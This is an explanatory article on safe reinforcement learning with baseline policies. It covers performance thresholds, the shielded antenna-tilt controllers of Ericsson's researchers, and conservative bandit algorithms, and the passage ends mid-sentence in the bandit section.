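# Baseline Policies as a Performance Benchmark for Safe Reinforcement Learning

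## Baseline policies and the minimum performance test

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to control something by acting on it and observing what follows. Safe reinforcement learning is the study of how to keep that process within acceptable bounds. In one method, engineers pick one or more existing controllers whose performance they accept, called baseline policies, and require the program to do at least as well, though they sometimes allow it to fall short by a small amount.

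### A controller that learns to set a threshold

*Selecting Offline Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Stochastic Network Control* (Helson, Alizadeh and Giovanidis, 2026), for example, simulates a mobile phone network with three base stations and five moving users. Each station has a connection threshold, and users connect to every station whose signal exceeds its threshold. Nobody connects if the thresholds are too high, but if they are all too low, every user connects to every station and data rates fall because the users share the same capacity. Good thresholds lie in between and change as the users move.

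The *state* is what the controller observes at a given moment. Here it consists of 23 numbers, which are the three thresholds, the fifteen signal strengths between stations and users, and a recent satisfaction score for each user. An *action* raises each station's threshold by a tenth of the full range, lowers it by the same amount or leaves it unchanged. After each action, the controller receives a *reward*, a single number that scores the result. Helson and colleagues use the users' average satisfaction, which rises with their data rates.

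A *policy* is a rule that gives an action, or probabilities over actions, for each state. "Raise the threshold of any station that serves more than three users" could be part of a policy, and a neural network that turns the same 23 numbers into the same kinds of action is a policy too. The *learner* is the program that revises its own policy as rewards come in. (Most of the literature says "agent".)

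One reward says little, because an action that helps now may do harm ten steps later. The *return* of a run is therefore the total reward over the whole run, often with later rewards discounted:

$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. At $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third as much as an immediate one, and at $\gamma = 1$ the return is the plain sum of rewards. Users move unpredictably, so the same policy produces different returns on different days. The *value* $V^\pi(s)$ of a policy $\pi$ is its expected return from state $s$, and $J(\pi)$ is the average of $V^\pi(s)$ over the states in which runs begin. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) describes the usual goal as finding the policy with the highest expected sum of rewards.

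### Trial and error on a live system

A learner that starts with no knowledge of its task has to try different actions. A common method usually takes the action that currently looks best and otherwise takes a random one. García and Fernández (2015), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning*, pointed out that most such methods do not account for the risk of the actions they try. In the network example, raising a threshold five times in a row takes it from the middle of its range to the top, where the station serves no one. This is harmless in a simulator, but in a real city people lose their connections. According to Helson and colleagues, that is why engineers in practice train such controllers on simulators.

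*Challenges of Real-World Reinforcement Learning* (2019) lists recurring features of real systems, including the lack of a good simulator, the expense or slowness of running the system, and strong safety constraints. Without a good simulator, the agent has to do some of its learning on the system itself or from its records, and something has to limit the damage meanwhile.

Most such systems already have a controller. According to *Cells on Autopilot* (Illian, Khalili and colleagues, 2026), mobile operators use experience and trial and error to set the parameters that steer phones between cells, and seldom adjust them afterwards. *An Agency-Transferring Model-Free Policy Enhancement Technique* (Bolychev, Malaniya and colleagues, 2026) mentions two similar cases, routing heuristics in logistics and rule-based trading strategies. These rules are unlikely to be optimal, but they are a natural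 reference because they have run on the real system. Their owner has measurements of how they perform, and the customers already live with the results.

How hard a baseline policy is to beat depends on who tuned it. In one Brazilian city, Illian and colleagues found that throughput per user in a cell differed by up to a factor of two between two hand-set configurations under roughly the same load. They compared their learner with the better configuration, which the operator had tuned for the area, and reported gains of up to 167%. On throughput, the same learner would have looked even better against the weaker configuration. The ranking of configurations also depends on the reward, which has to be fixed before they can be compared. In one simulated scenario, the configuration with lower throughput spread the load slightly more evenly.

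### The admission criterion and the comparison point

Call the set of baselines $B$. The *admission criterion* is the minimum performance that a policy must reach to enter the set:

$$J(b) \ge c \quad \text{for every baseline } b \text{ in } B.$$

The number $c$ comes from outside the learning problem. *A Safe Reinforcement Learning Architecture for Antenna Tilt Optimisation* (Aumayr, Feghhi and colleagues, 2020) describes an antenna controller for which the network operator's experts set the acceptable level, since an engineer can't derive from the mathematics what service customers will tolerate.

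The learner's policy then faces a test of its own:

$$J(\pi) \ge m - \varepsilon.$$

Here $m$ is the *comparison point* and $\varepsilon$ the *slack*, the shortfall that the designer tolerates. With several baselines there are three obvious candidates for $m$:

- the worst baseline, $\min_{b} J(b)$
- the average baseline, $\frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{b} J(b)$, where $|B|$ is the number of baselines
- the best baseline, $\max_{b} J(b)$

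Suppose the minimum score is $c = 55$ and four hand-written controllers score 40, 60, 70 and 95. The first is excluded because it scores below $c$. The other three have a worst score of 60, an average of 75 and a best score of 95, and a learner can be compared with any of these. A learner that scores 72 beats the worst baseline but falls 3 short of the average and 23 short of the best. With a slack of 5, it would pass against the average. Another option is to compare the learner in each state with the highest value that any baseline achieves from that state. *Offline Imitation Learning from Multiple Baselines with Applications to Compiler Optimization* (2024) describes this standard as significantly stronger than matching the best single baseline in each context.

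Every admitted baseline scores at least $c$, so a learner that matches the worst one with no slack also scores at least $c$. With slack $\varepsilon$, the guaranteed minimum drops to $c - \varepsilon$ if the worst baseline scores exactly $c$. In the example, the worst baseline scores 5 points above $c$, so the learner still scores at least $c$ with any slack up to 5.

Slack can also be a fraction $\alpha$ of the baseline's performance $m$, so that the learner must reach $(1-\alpha)m$. This works when performance is never negative, as in *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2020), where rewards lie between zero and a known maximum. When performance is negative, the threshold becomes stricter than the baseline itself. For example, a baseline of $-10$ with 10% slack gives a threshold of $-9$. The antenna controller's reward is never positive,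 so its designer would need a fixed slack.

Expected return is one possible entry requirement among several. Bolychev and colleagues formalise a "functional" baseline as one that brings the system to a goal region and keeps it there with high probability:

$$\mathbb{P}\left[\lim_{t\to\infty} d(S_t) = 0\right] \ge 1 - \varepsilon'.$$

In this condition, $d(S_t)$ is the distance from the state at time $t$ to the goal region, and $\varepsilon'$ is the tolerated probability of failure. The condition must hold from every starting state. This is stricter than requiring a high average success probability over starting states, because the average can stay high even if a controller fails from a rare starting state. Their theory relies on the stricter requirement, but they do not insist on it in practice.

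The worst baseline is the policy with the lowest *expected* return, which may not be the policy with the worst possible outcome. García and Fernández reproduce an example in which two policies have expected returns of $311 + 2\gamma$ and $310 + 2\gamma$. The first can fall to $44 + 2\gamma$ in a bad run, while the second never falls below its expectation. The first still does better by one point in a test on $J$. If the risk of a bad run matters, the performance measure has to include it, because choosing the worst, average or best baseline does not account for it.

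### Actions, policies and records

So far the test has applied to a whole policy. Designers also apply it to a single action and to the cumulative record, and the results can differ.

A component between the learner and the system, often called a *safety shield*, can check a single action by comparing it with what a baseline would do in the same state, then deciding which action to carry out. Aumayr and colleagues follow this approach. It is quick and catches obviously bad actions before they happen, but it can miss later consequences. Garcelon and colleagues note that an action may be safe for one step and still lead to states from which good performance is impossible. For example, lowering a threshold might raise everyone's data rate for a minute but leave the station badly overloaded when the next crowd arrives.

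A whole-policy test accounts for those later consequences because $J$ covers complete runs. The designer usually applies it before the policy is deployed, using past data. It does not protect against what the learner does while it is still searching for that policy.

The cumulative record covers exactly that period. In its simplest form, for tasks in which actions do not change the state, the condition reads

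$$\sum_{i=1}^{t} r(a_i) \ge (1-\alpha)\, t\, r(b) \quad \text{for every } t,$$

where $r(a_i)$ is the expected reward of the learner's $i$-th action and $r(b)$ that of the baseline's action. Take a baseline that earns 10 per step and a tolerance of 10%, so that the learner must average at least 9. Suppose the learner earns 5 per step for its first 20 steps, while it experiments, and 12 from then on. The final policy beats the baseline comfortably. The record is a different matter: after 20 steps the learner has 100 where the condition demands 180, and it does not get back above the line until step 47. An operator who cares about the finished product would accept this learner, and one who has to serve customers in the meantime might not.

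Testing cumulative performance also allows a learner to take a poor step if its earlier gains offset the loss, whereas checking each action separately would rule that step out.

### Two meanings of "safe"

García and Fernández defined safe reinforcement learning as learning to maximise expected return in problems where it is important to "ensure reasonable system performance and/or respect safety constraints", during learning, deployment or both. Later work has often treated the performance and safety requirements separately.

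In the first sense, a policy is safe if it does no worse than a reference policy. Aumayr and colleagues consider their learner safe when it matches or beats an existing controller that performs acceptably. *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret* (2016) uses the word for a policy guaranteed to improve on the baseline. An earlier form of the idea appears in the 2015 survey, which has a category for methods in which a teacher advises the learner during exploration. The teacher may be a simple controller and need not be an expert.

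On the second meaning, a policy is safe if it never breaks a stated constraint, or breaks it no more often than a stated limit allows. Bista (2026), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a textbook, lists seven notions of safety, most of them variations on this one. The strictest requires that the system never enter a forbidden state. A weaker and very common one adds a cost signal $k_t$ beside the reward and caps its expected total:

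$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^t k_t\right] \le d.$$

This cap applies to the average over runs, so individual runs can exceed $d$.

A policy can be safe in one of these senses and unsafe in the other. Suppose a network must deliver no more than 2% of its data packets late, and its existing controller averages 80 megabits per second with 1% late. A learner that averages 90 megabits per second with 5% late is safe in the first sense but not the second. One that averages 70 with no late packets is safe only in the second sense. Bista describes a controller like the first learner, which raises average bandwidth but violates latency limits, and calls it unacceptable.

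Subtracting a penalty from the reward for each late packet narrows the gap but does not close it, because, as Bista warns, a learner may accept even a large penalty if it expects enough reward elsewhere. Lateness could instead be the performance measure, so that the learner must be late no more often than the baseline. This protects the 2% limit only if the baseline meets it, and some baselines do not. *Accelerating Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constraint-mismatched Policies* (2020) explicitly allows the baseline to be a heuristic that ignores the constraints. Even when a baseline is sound, the learned policy may keep only some of its good properties. In *A Universal Policy Wrapper With Guarantees*, Malaniya, Bolychev and Osinenko (2026) switch between a learned policy and a trusted fallback so that the system still reaches its goal, but they state that their method neither detects nor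 prevents constraint violations along the way.

### Four questions for each case

The claim "at least as good as the baseline" is incomplete until the designer specifies what is being compared, with which baseline, over what period, and with what certainty. Garcelon and colleagues, for instance, compare expected cumulative reward with that of a single known baseline, and their guarantee holds with high probability at every moment of the learning process.

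The period a guarantee covers matters because a baseline may be used only in training or only in deployment. Bolychev and colleagues let the baseline take most of the actions early in training and then phase it out, so the finished policy runs alone. Malaniya and colleagues instead start with a fully trained policy and keep a fallback available during deployment. Extending a guarantee from one period to the other requires further argument.

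As for how surely, every performance figure is an estimate from a limited number of runs or records. The usual formal answer, found for example in *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure* (2025), is a probability:

$$\mathbb{P}\left[J(\pi) \ge J(b) - \zeta\right] \ge 1 - \delta.$$

Here $\zeta$ is the slack and $\delta$ is the accepted chance that the new policy falls short by more than $\zeta$. When the simulated users of Helson and colleagues moved about freely, a mediocre policy sometimes outscored an expert one by chance. They tested three learning methods with 30 runs each, on a scale where a random policy averages 0 and the expert 100. The mean scores ranged from 81.5 to 84.8, with standard deviations of around 50. Each mean therefore has a standard error of about 9 points, nearly three times the gap between the top and bottom methods. Separating those two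 with reasonable confidence would take roughly 1,800 runs of each, which is easy in a simulator but difficult on a working phone network.

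## Antenna tilt: comparing a learner with two existing controllers

The antenna controller designed by Aumayr and colleagues at the network equipment maker Ericsson applies the baseline test to individual actions while the learner is still learning. An earlier version of the paper, *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Antenna Tilt Optimisation using Shielding and Multiple Baselines* (Feghhi, Aumayr and colleagues, 2020), describes the controller and the requirement that the system maintain its minimum performance at all times.

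### The tilt problem

Each antenna on a phone mast serves an area called a cell. The antennas point slightly downwards, and on many masts the operator can change the angle remotely. A steeper downtilt concentrates the signal near the mast, which gives users there a stronger signal and more capacity, and reduces interference in neighbouring cells. But if the antenna points too far down, users at the edge of the cell no longer receive a usable signal.

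Feghhi and colleagues describe each cell by four numbers between 0 and 1:

$$s_t = [\theta_t,\ \mathrm{COV}_t,\ \mathrm{CAP}_t,\ \mathrm{QUAL}_t].$$

Here $\theta_t$ is the downtilt at time $t$. The other three measure risk, so lower is better: COV is the risk of insufficient coverage, CAP the risk of insufficient capacity, and QUAL the risk of poor signal quality, which stands for interference with neighbouring cells. There are three actions: decrease the downtilt by one step, leave it alone, or increase it by one step. The reward is

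$$r_t = -\log\left(1 + \mathrm{COV}_t^2 + \mathrm{CAP}_t^2 + \mathrm{QUAL}_t^2\right).$$

With the natural logarithm, this is 0 when all three risks are zero and about $-1.39$ when all three are at their maximum. Because the risks are squared, one large risk lowers the reward more than several small ones with the same total. Three risks of 0.2 give a reward of $-0.11$, while a single risk of 0.6 gives $-0.31$. Different situations can also get the same reward. With CAP at zero, a coverage risk of 0.5 and no quality risk gives $-0.22$, and so does a coverage risk of 0.3 with a quality risk of 0.4. An operator with many customers at the edge of the cell would probably prefer the lower coverage risk, even though the rewards are equal.

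The discount factor is zero, so the learner tries to maximise only the next reward. Vannella, Jeong and Proutiere (2020) also treat tilt control as a one-step problem in *Off-policy Learning for Remote Electrical Tilt Optimization*, where they learn it from logged data. This is reasonable as long as a tilt change has most of its effect straight away.

### The shield and its two baselines

At each step, the learner and the baselines send proposed actions to the safety shield, which carries out one of them. The shield then sends the result and the executed action back to the learner and the baselines.

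One of the two baselines is a rule-based algorithm already used for tilt control, which suggests an action based on the three risk figures. The other is a neural network that Feghhi and colleagues trained offline on historical tilt changes. They assume that each baseline is safe only in part of the state space. For example, rules that engineers tuned for one district may work badly in another, but a second baseline could be safe there.

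The shield can also take proposals from several learners at once, and a separate module chooses among them. Feghhi and colleagues tested two rules for this choice, the State Predictor and the k-Shield.

### Choosing by forecast: the State Predictor

The State Predictor is a neural network that takes the four state numbers and a proposed action, and forecasts the three risk figures after that action. Feghhi and colleagues trained it beforehand on simulated data, with randomly varied conditions so that the examples covered many tilts and states. At each step the shield

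1. collects the proposals,
2. asks the network for a forecast for each one, and
3. carries out the action with the best forecast.

Feghhi and colleagues do not spell out how the three figures combine into one ranking, but the reward formula would do the job. Suppose the three proposals differ and the forecasts are these:

| Proposed by | Action | COV | CAP | QUAL | Forecast reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
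| Learner | more downtilt | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 | −0.13 |
| Rule-based baseline | no change | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | −0.11 |
| Offline-trained baseline | less downtilt | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.35 | −0.16 |

The shield leaves the tilt unchanged. It would have accepted the learner's proposal if its forecast had been better than both baselines' forecasts. The shield therefore compares the learner's proposal with the best baseline proposal in the current state. It requires no minimum score, so if every proposal is bad, it carries out the least bad one.

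How much this guarantees depends on the forecasts. Suppose that every forecast reward $\hat r$ lies within $e$ of the true reward $r$. The chosen action $a$ has the highest forecast, so for the action $b$ of any baseline

$$r(s,a) \ \ge\ \hat r(s,a) - e \ \ge\ \hat r(s,b) - e \ \ge\ r(s,b) - 2e.$$

The system's choice at each step is therefore at most $2e$ worse than the best baseline proposal. Feghhi and colleagues derive no such bound, and $e$ would be hard to establish for states unlike those in the training data, such as the hours after a neighbouring mast fails. They mention that a model trained on data from a real mobile network performed similarly well, and that adding further measurements to the input did not noticeably improve accuracy. But the input describes a single cell and omits what the neighbouring antennas will do at the same moment. Picking the highest forecast also favours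 actions whose forecasts are too optimistic.

Errors in the other direction last longer, because when the State Predictor underrates a good action, the shield rejects it and the system collects no data that would correct the forecast. *Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects* (2022) points out that an inaccurate shield can discard actions that are safe and even optimal. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) updates its shield continuously from new data, but getting that data may require trying actions that the current shield forbids, so the method has to balance safety against exploration.

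Even with perfect forecasts, the shield would compare rewards only one step ahead, so the shielded system could still do much worse than the baseline over time. Suppose the reward in some cell is $-0.20$ at a downtilt of 4 degrees, $-0.25$ at 5 and $-0.10$ at 6, and each action can move the antenna by one degree. Over 20 steps, a rule-based controller that starts at 4 degrees and moves to 6 collects $-0.25$ once and $-0.10$ 19 times, for a total of $-2.15$. If a learner proposes staying at 4 degrees, the shield chooses that action at every step because $-0.20$ is better than $-0.25$, and the total is $-4.00$. This can't happen if reward rises steadily up to a single best angle, which may be typical of one antenna in a stable network. It becomes more likely when an improvement requires several antennas to move together.

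The small number of actions also limits what the learner can add. A controller could use the State Predictor to evaluate all three actions and take the best, without a learner or a baseline. Judged by the predictor's forecasts, it would never do worse than the shield. Proposals become useful when there are too many actions to check one by one, or once the learner is more accurate than the predictor. In the second case, however, the predictor's forecasts still determine the final choice.

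### Handing over by chance: the k-Shield

The k-Shield makes no forecasts. At each step it picks a baseline with probability $k$ and the learner with probability $1-k$:

$$\pi_C = p \sum_{i} \omega^i \pi_s^i + (1-p)\,\pi_L, \qquad p \sim \mathrm{Bernoulli}(k).$$

Here $\pi_C$ is the policy in control, $\pi_L$ is the learner's policy and $\pi_s^i$ is the $i$-th baseline. When $p = 1$, the shield draws one baseline according to preset weights $b_i$ that sum to 1, and sets $\omega^i$ to 1 for that baseline and to 0 for the others. For example, with $k = 0.8$ and weights of 0.75 and 0.25, the rule-based baseline acts 60% of the time, the offline-trained one 20% and the learner 20%.

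At the start $k$ is close to 1. After every $w$ episodes, the shield compares the average reward of the latest $w$ episodes with that of the $w$ before them. If the average has not fallen, $k$ drops by a fixed amount $d$:

$$k \leftarrow \begin{cases} \max(0,\ k-d) & \text{if } \hat R_{\text{latest}} \ge \hat R_{\text{previous}} \\ k & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Feghhi and colleagues tried $d$ at 0.1 and 0.2 and $w$ at 2 and 5, found very small differences, and chose $d = 0.1$ and $w = 2$. With these values, a complete handover from $k = 1$ takes at least ten successful updates, or 20 episodes, plus two episodes at the start that serve only as the first point of comparison. Over those 20 episodes, the learner's share of the actions rises from 0% to 90% and averages 45%. Starting from $k = 0.95$ takes the same number of episodes.

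The k-Shield does not check individual actions at all. It limits how often the learner acts, so what it controls is an average. If the baseline earns $r_b$ per step and the learner a lower amount $r_L$, the expected reward falls short of the baseline's by $(1-k)(r_b - r_L)$. To keep that within a slack $\varepsilon$, the designer needs

$$k \ \ge\ 1 - \frac{\varepsilon}{r_b - r_L}.$$

With $r_b = -0.10$, $r_L = -0.30$ and a slack of 0.05, $k$ has to stay at 0.75 or above until the learner improves.

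Nothing in the update rule enforces this, because the shield compares the reward with its own past and never with the baseline's. Suppose the learner in this example does not improve at all, and ignore random variation. The first updates go as follows:

| Episodes | $k$ | Average reward | Against the previous two episodes | New $k$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 1.0 | −0.10 | nothing to compare | 1.0 |
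| 3–4 | 1.0 | −0.10 | equal | 0.9 |
| 5–6 | 0.9 | −0.12 | lower | 0.9 |
| 7–8 | 0.9 | −0.12 | equal | 0.8 |
| 9–10 | 0.8 | −0.14 | lower | 0.8 |
| 11–12 | 0.8 | −0.14 | equal | 0.7 |

Each cut in $k$ lowers the reward, which blocks the next cut. Two episodes later, the lower reward has become the standard for comparison, so the comparison comes out equal and $k$ falls again. After 40 episodes the learner is in full control and its loss is three times the baseline's. Random variation does not prevent this. If rewards only fluctuate around a constant level, about half of the comparisons succeed by chance, and the handover again takes around 40 episodes. The fluctuations are probably large, since every antenna is reset to a random tilt at the end of each episode and each average covers only two episodes.

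The rule also never raises $k$, so the baselines stay out of use even if the network changes after the handover and the learner starts to fail. A designer could repair both faults by recording the baseline's reward during the early episodes, when it takes nearly every action, then lowering $k$ only while the current reward is at least that high and raising it when the reward drops below that level.

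### What happened in simulation

Feghhi and colleagues simulated an urban network with 7 base stations, 21 cells and 2,000 users. The downtilt ranged from 1 to 16 degrees, and each cell applied the same policy independently. They tested a deep Q-network, which estimates the expected reward of each action and usually picks the action with the highest estimate, and an actor-critic learner, in which one network proposes actions and another evaluates them. They ran each experiment six times with different random seeds, and the published curves show the mean, minimum and maximum.

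In the experiments that used only the rule-based baseline, an unshielded deep Q-network started with much lower reward and much higher risk than the baseline, especially in coverage. With the State Predictor, the same learner stayed close to the baseline from the start and slightly outperformed it early on. The k-Shield also followed the baseline while the learner was weak, then shifted towards the learner as the learner's reward overtook the baseline's. The actor-critic learner showed similar trends.

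These runs support the claim that the shield removes most of the early damage. They provide less evidence about the long run, since Feghhi and colleagues concentrated on early training and relied on previous work to show that reinforcement learning eventually has the advantage. The faulty k-Shield handover in the example above did not occur, because the learner improved. The simulation was also easier than the problem that motivates tilt control, because capacity did not respond to the tilt in any experiment and the system never had to trade coverage against capacity.

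In the experiments with two baselines, the offline-trained one performed worse than the rule-based one. The State Predictor was able to pick the better of their proposals. The k-Shield's results depended on its preset weights. Reward and coverage reached good levels faster when the rule-based baseline had more weight, while differences in quality were within the margin of error. An operator who uses preset weights therefore has to know in advance which baseline is better. Feghhi and colleagues suggest weights that vary with the state, but the experiments used fixed ones.

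The main argument for using several baselines is that each can cover states in which another fails. Testing this requires two baselines with different weaknesses and a separate score for each region of the state space, but here one baseline was better overall. Feghhi and colleagues acknowledge a more basic limitation, that without at least one safe baseline the shield cannot determine whether a proposed action is safe enough.

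### What an overridden action does to learning

A shield that replaces the learner's action also changes what the learner can find out. A Q-learner keeps an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the return from taking action $a$ in state $s$, and after each step moves it towards the observed result:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \eta\left[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\right].$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate and $s'$ is the next state. With $\gamma = 0$, the estimate is a running average of the rewards that followed $a$. If the learner proposes one action and the shield carries out another, the designer has to decide which action's estimate to update.

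Suppose that in some state, more downtilt would give a reward of $-0.50$ and no change would give $-0.10$. The learner proposes more downtilt, the baseline proposes no change, and the shield follows the baseline, so the reward is $-0.10$. If the learner credits this reward to its own proposal, its estimate for more downtilt gradually approaches $-0.10$, the same as for no change. The error doesn't show in the rewards while the baseline is in control. Once the k-Shield hands control to the learner, the learner increases the downtilt and the reward falls to $-0.50$.

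During the handover, crediting the reward to the proposed action also makes good and bad actions harder to tell apart. At $k = 0.9$, a learner that always proposes more downtilt in this state would get $-0.10$ nine times out of ten and $-0.50$ once, an average of $-0.14$. At $k = 0.5$ the average is $-0.30$. The apparent value of the same proposal thus changes with $k$, even though the network has not changed. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* and Bista therefore both recommend tying the reward to the action that the shield chose. The Ericsson design makes this possible because the shield reports the executed action to the learner.

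Even when the reward is credited to the action actually carried out, the learner learns nothing about the action it proposed. This can be a problem here because rewards are never positive. If the estimates start at zero, an untried action looks better than anything the learner has experienced, so the learner keeps proposing more downtilt and the shield keeps blocking it. The k-Shield occasionally carries out the proposal, which lets the learner discover how bad the action is, at the expense of sometimes taking it. The State Predictor may never carry it out, so a learner trained with it can have badly wrong estimates for the very actions the shield is meant to prevent.

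*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), which builds shields from formal safety rules, considers two ways to treat an action that the shield rejects. The learner can assign the rejected action a penalty, and so learn to avoid it without ever trying it, or assign it the reward of the action that replaced it. The shield has to stay on after training in either case, because a penalty does not guarantee that the final policy contains no unsafe actions, and the replacement's reward gives the learner no reason to avoid them. Giving the rejected action the replacement's reward is therefore legitimate with a permanent shield, but a mistake with one that the designer means to withdraw, such as the k-Shield.

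In *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025) analysed this choice for continuous actions, where a safeguard moves each unsafe action to the nearest safe one. The designer can treat the safeguard as part of the policy or as part of the environment, in which case the learner optimises its proposals for a system that corrects them. They proved that the optimal values are the same under mild assumptions. Both approaches can impair learning, because many different unsafe proposals lead to the same safe action and the same reward, which doesn't indicate how far each proposal was from safe. They found this more harmful when the safeguard was part of the policy. When it is part of the environment, a common remedy is a penalty that grows with the size of the correction. The tilt controller has the same problem on a smaller scale. If the baseline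 leaves the antenna alone, proposals to raise and to lower it produce identical results.

Experiments on other tasks suggest that penalties help. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) compared three ways to keep a learner's actions within a verified safe set, on a pendulum and a simulated quadrotor. Replacing unsafe actions worked best on average over five learning algorithms, and a penalty for each intervention improved training further. The replacement action could come from a fallback controller, which resembles Ericsson's use of a baseline, but those experiments had a way to verify which actions were safe, and the tilt controller does not. In *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022), a learner also did better when it received negative rewards for blocked actions as well as the rewards for executed ones.

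In the same work, when the experimenters removed the shield after training, policies trained without a shield clearly outperformed those trained with one and broke the safety rules less often. The shielded learners had never experienced the situations that the shield prevented. A gradual handover like the k-Shield's should reduce this problem, since the learner takes over while training continues, but Feghhi and colleagues did not compare it with abrupt removal.

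A learning algorithm converges if its estimates eventually settle on the right values. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* explains that algorithms that converge without a shield still converge with one, as long as the shield's corrections do not change over time. A fixed State Predictor with fixed baselines and one learner meets this condition. A setup with several learners does not, because the replacement for a rejected action may come from another learner that is still changing. The k-Shield also fails the condition because it changes by design. This matters little for a Q-learner that updates its estimates for the actions actually executed, provided that every action is tried often enough, because those estimates describe the network and not the shield. A changing shield is more of a problem for a basic actor-critic learner, because its updates assume that it chose the actions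 itself.

### From the simulator to live networks

Ericsson has since used reinforcement learning to adjust antennas in live networks, but its public descriptions show a different way of limiting risk. Ericsson's *AI*, an article on two trials, describes one with the operator MásMóvil in Málaga, Spain. The learner did all its early, erratic exploration on a *digital twin*, a software model that imitates the network, so it needed no baseline as a fallback at that stage. It then adjusted the tilt of 127 cells over five weeks, with no expert filtering the changes beforehand, and download speeds in busy hours rose by 12%.

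A gradual handover may be impractical on a live network at the pace of that trial, which made eight rounds of changes in five weeks. If the k-Shield's training episodes are 20 steps long, as its test episodes are, its fastest handover takes 400 rounds. That would take 250 weeks, or nearly five years, at the MásMóvil pace, but under seven hours for a system that acted every minute.

Two of Ericsson's current products use reinforcement learning for this kind of work. One sets remote electrical tilt, and Ericsson reports that it increased download throughput by 11% in a highly congested group of cells. The other, according to Ericsson, controls the vertical tilt and horizontal width of the beams from more advanced antennas. Investing News Network's *Verizon and Ericsson partner to transform AI-native Autonomous Networks* reports that this second product ran around the clock without human intervention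 in the American operator Verizon's network, with gains of up to 8.9% in download throughput and 8% in upload throughput. Those are the best results, so the average gains may have been much smaller. Neither the product pages nor the article on the trials mentions a shield that compares each proposal with an older controller's. The closest equivalent to the State Predictor is in Ericsson's automation software, which Ericsson says scores each proposed change on performance, cost and risk, evaluates it with digital twins, and can undo it.

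Comparison with an existing controller is still a way to judge results afterwards. At Expo 2025 in Osaka, SoftBank and Ericsson tested a system that reads the distribution of users every minute and reshapes the antenna beams. RCR Wireless' *SoftBank, Ericsson use AI to optimize massive MIMO coverage* (2026) reports that average download speed rose from 76.9 to 95.5 megabits per second when traffic was changing rapidly. Conventional systems use timed presets, which often work poorly when bad weather or a schedule change moves the crowd. The companies have started installing the new system at large venues in Tokyo.

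*Optimizing Reinforcement Learning Training over Digital Twin Enabled Multi-fidelity Networks* (2026) trains a tilt controller on a mixture of real and simulated data. Data from the real network is more accurate but takes more communication to collect, so the method also has to set how much of each to use. *Site-Specific Cell Shaping* (2026) lists recent work on Bayesian optimisation, which builds a statistical model of how settings affect performance and uses it to choose the next setting to try. *Collaborative Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2026) applies a version with safety guarantees to mobile networks. It treats performance and safety as separate functions, so a gain in one cannot hide a loss in the other, and is designed to find a good configuration with few trials on the live system.

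## A default web page: spending a performance budget

The State Predictor in the antenna controller evaluates each action only by its next reward. Conservative bandit algorithms apply the baseline test to cumulative reward, so earlier gains can offset losses from later experiments.

*Conservative Bandits* (Wu, Shariff and colleagues, 2016) introduces the problem with a fictional company, Zonlex, which earns a small amount for each click on its landing page. Its engineers have refined the page for years. The manager suspects that other content would earn more, but the company needs cash and can never let its revenue fall more than 10% below what the current page would earn. Ordinary learning algorithms experiment most at the start, when there are no earlier gains to cover the losses.

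Zonlex could run an A/B test that shows alternative pages to a fixed 10% of visitors. Even if those pages earned nothing, the company would lose only 10% of its revenue. But when two pages perform almost equally well, the test takes a long time to show which is better, and a manager who stops it early may miss the better one.

### The bandit problem and the budget

In a multi-armed bandit problem, the learner picks one of several options (the "arms") in each round and sees the reward of that option only. Let each round be one visitor, with a reward of 1 for a click and 0 otherwise. Option 0 is the default page and options 1 to $K$ are the alternatives. Option $i$ has an unknown expected reward $\mu_i$, which here is its click rate. If $\mu^*$ is the highest click rate and $I_t$ the page shown in round $t$, the regret after $n$ rounds is

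$$R_n = n\mu^* - \sum_{t=1}^{n} \mu_{I_t}.$$

The learner should keep this small while its expected total never falls below a share $1-\alpha$ of the default's. For Zonlex, the slack $\alpha$ is 0.1. The *performance budget* is the margin above that share,

$$Z_t = \sum_{s=1}^{t} \big[\mu_{I_s} - (1-\alpha)\,\mu_0\big],$$

and the constraint is that $Z_t \ge 0$ in every round.

Suppose the default page has a click rate of 0.5, so the company must average at least 0.45. Showing the default page once adds 0.05 to the budget. A page with a click rate of 0.6 adds 0.15, one with a rate of 0.4 uses up 0.05, and one that nobody clicks uses up 0.45.

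The default page adds the same amount every round because a bandit has no state that earlier choices could change. Garcelon and colleagues point out that when actions do change the state, the baseline's total may differ greatly from a fixed amount per round. The constraint applies to expected rewards, so a run of bad luck that pushes actual revenue below 90% does not violate it.

### Conservative UCB, line by line

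The learner does not know the click rates of the alternatives, so it cannot calculate $Z_t$. Wu and colleagues' algorithm, Conservative UCB, works with a pessimistic estimate. UCB stands for "upper confidence bound", a standard bandit method that picks the option with the highest plausible reward. In each round the algorithm

1. computes a confidence interval for each alternative, from a lower bound $\lambda_i(t)$ to an upper bound $\theta_i(t)$, and sets both bounds for the default to its known value $\mu_0$,
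2. takes the option $J_t$ with the highest upper bound as its proposal,
3. estimates what the budget would be after this proposal, counting option $i$ at its lower bound for each of the $n_i$ times it has shown that option so far,

$$\xi_t = \lambda_{J_t}(t) + \sum_{i=0}^{K} n_i\,\lambda_i(t) - (1-\alpha)\,\mu_0\,t,$$

4. and shows $J_t$ if $\xi_t \ge 0$, or the default page otherwise.

The first two steps are optimistic. An untested page has a wide interval with a high upper bound, so the algorithm proposes it early. The third step is pessimistic because it values every alternative at its lower bound. It also revalues old trials in every round. If a page turns out to be good, its lower bound rises and its earlier showings count for more.

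Take the default at 0.5 with 10% slack. An untested page has a lower bound of zero, because click rates cannot be negative. If the algorithm has shown only the default so far, it can try the new page once

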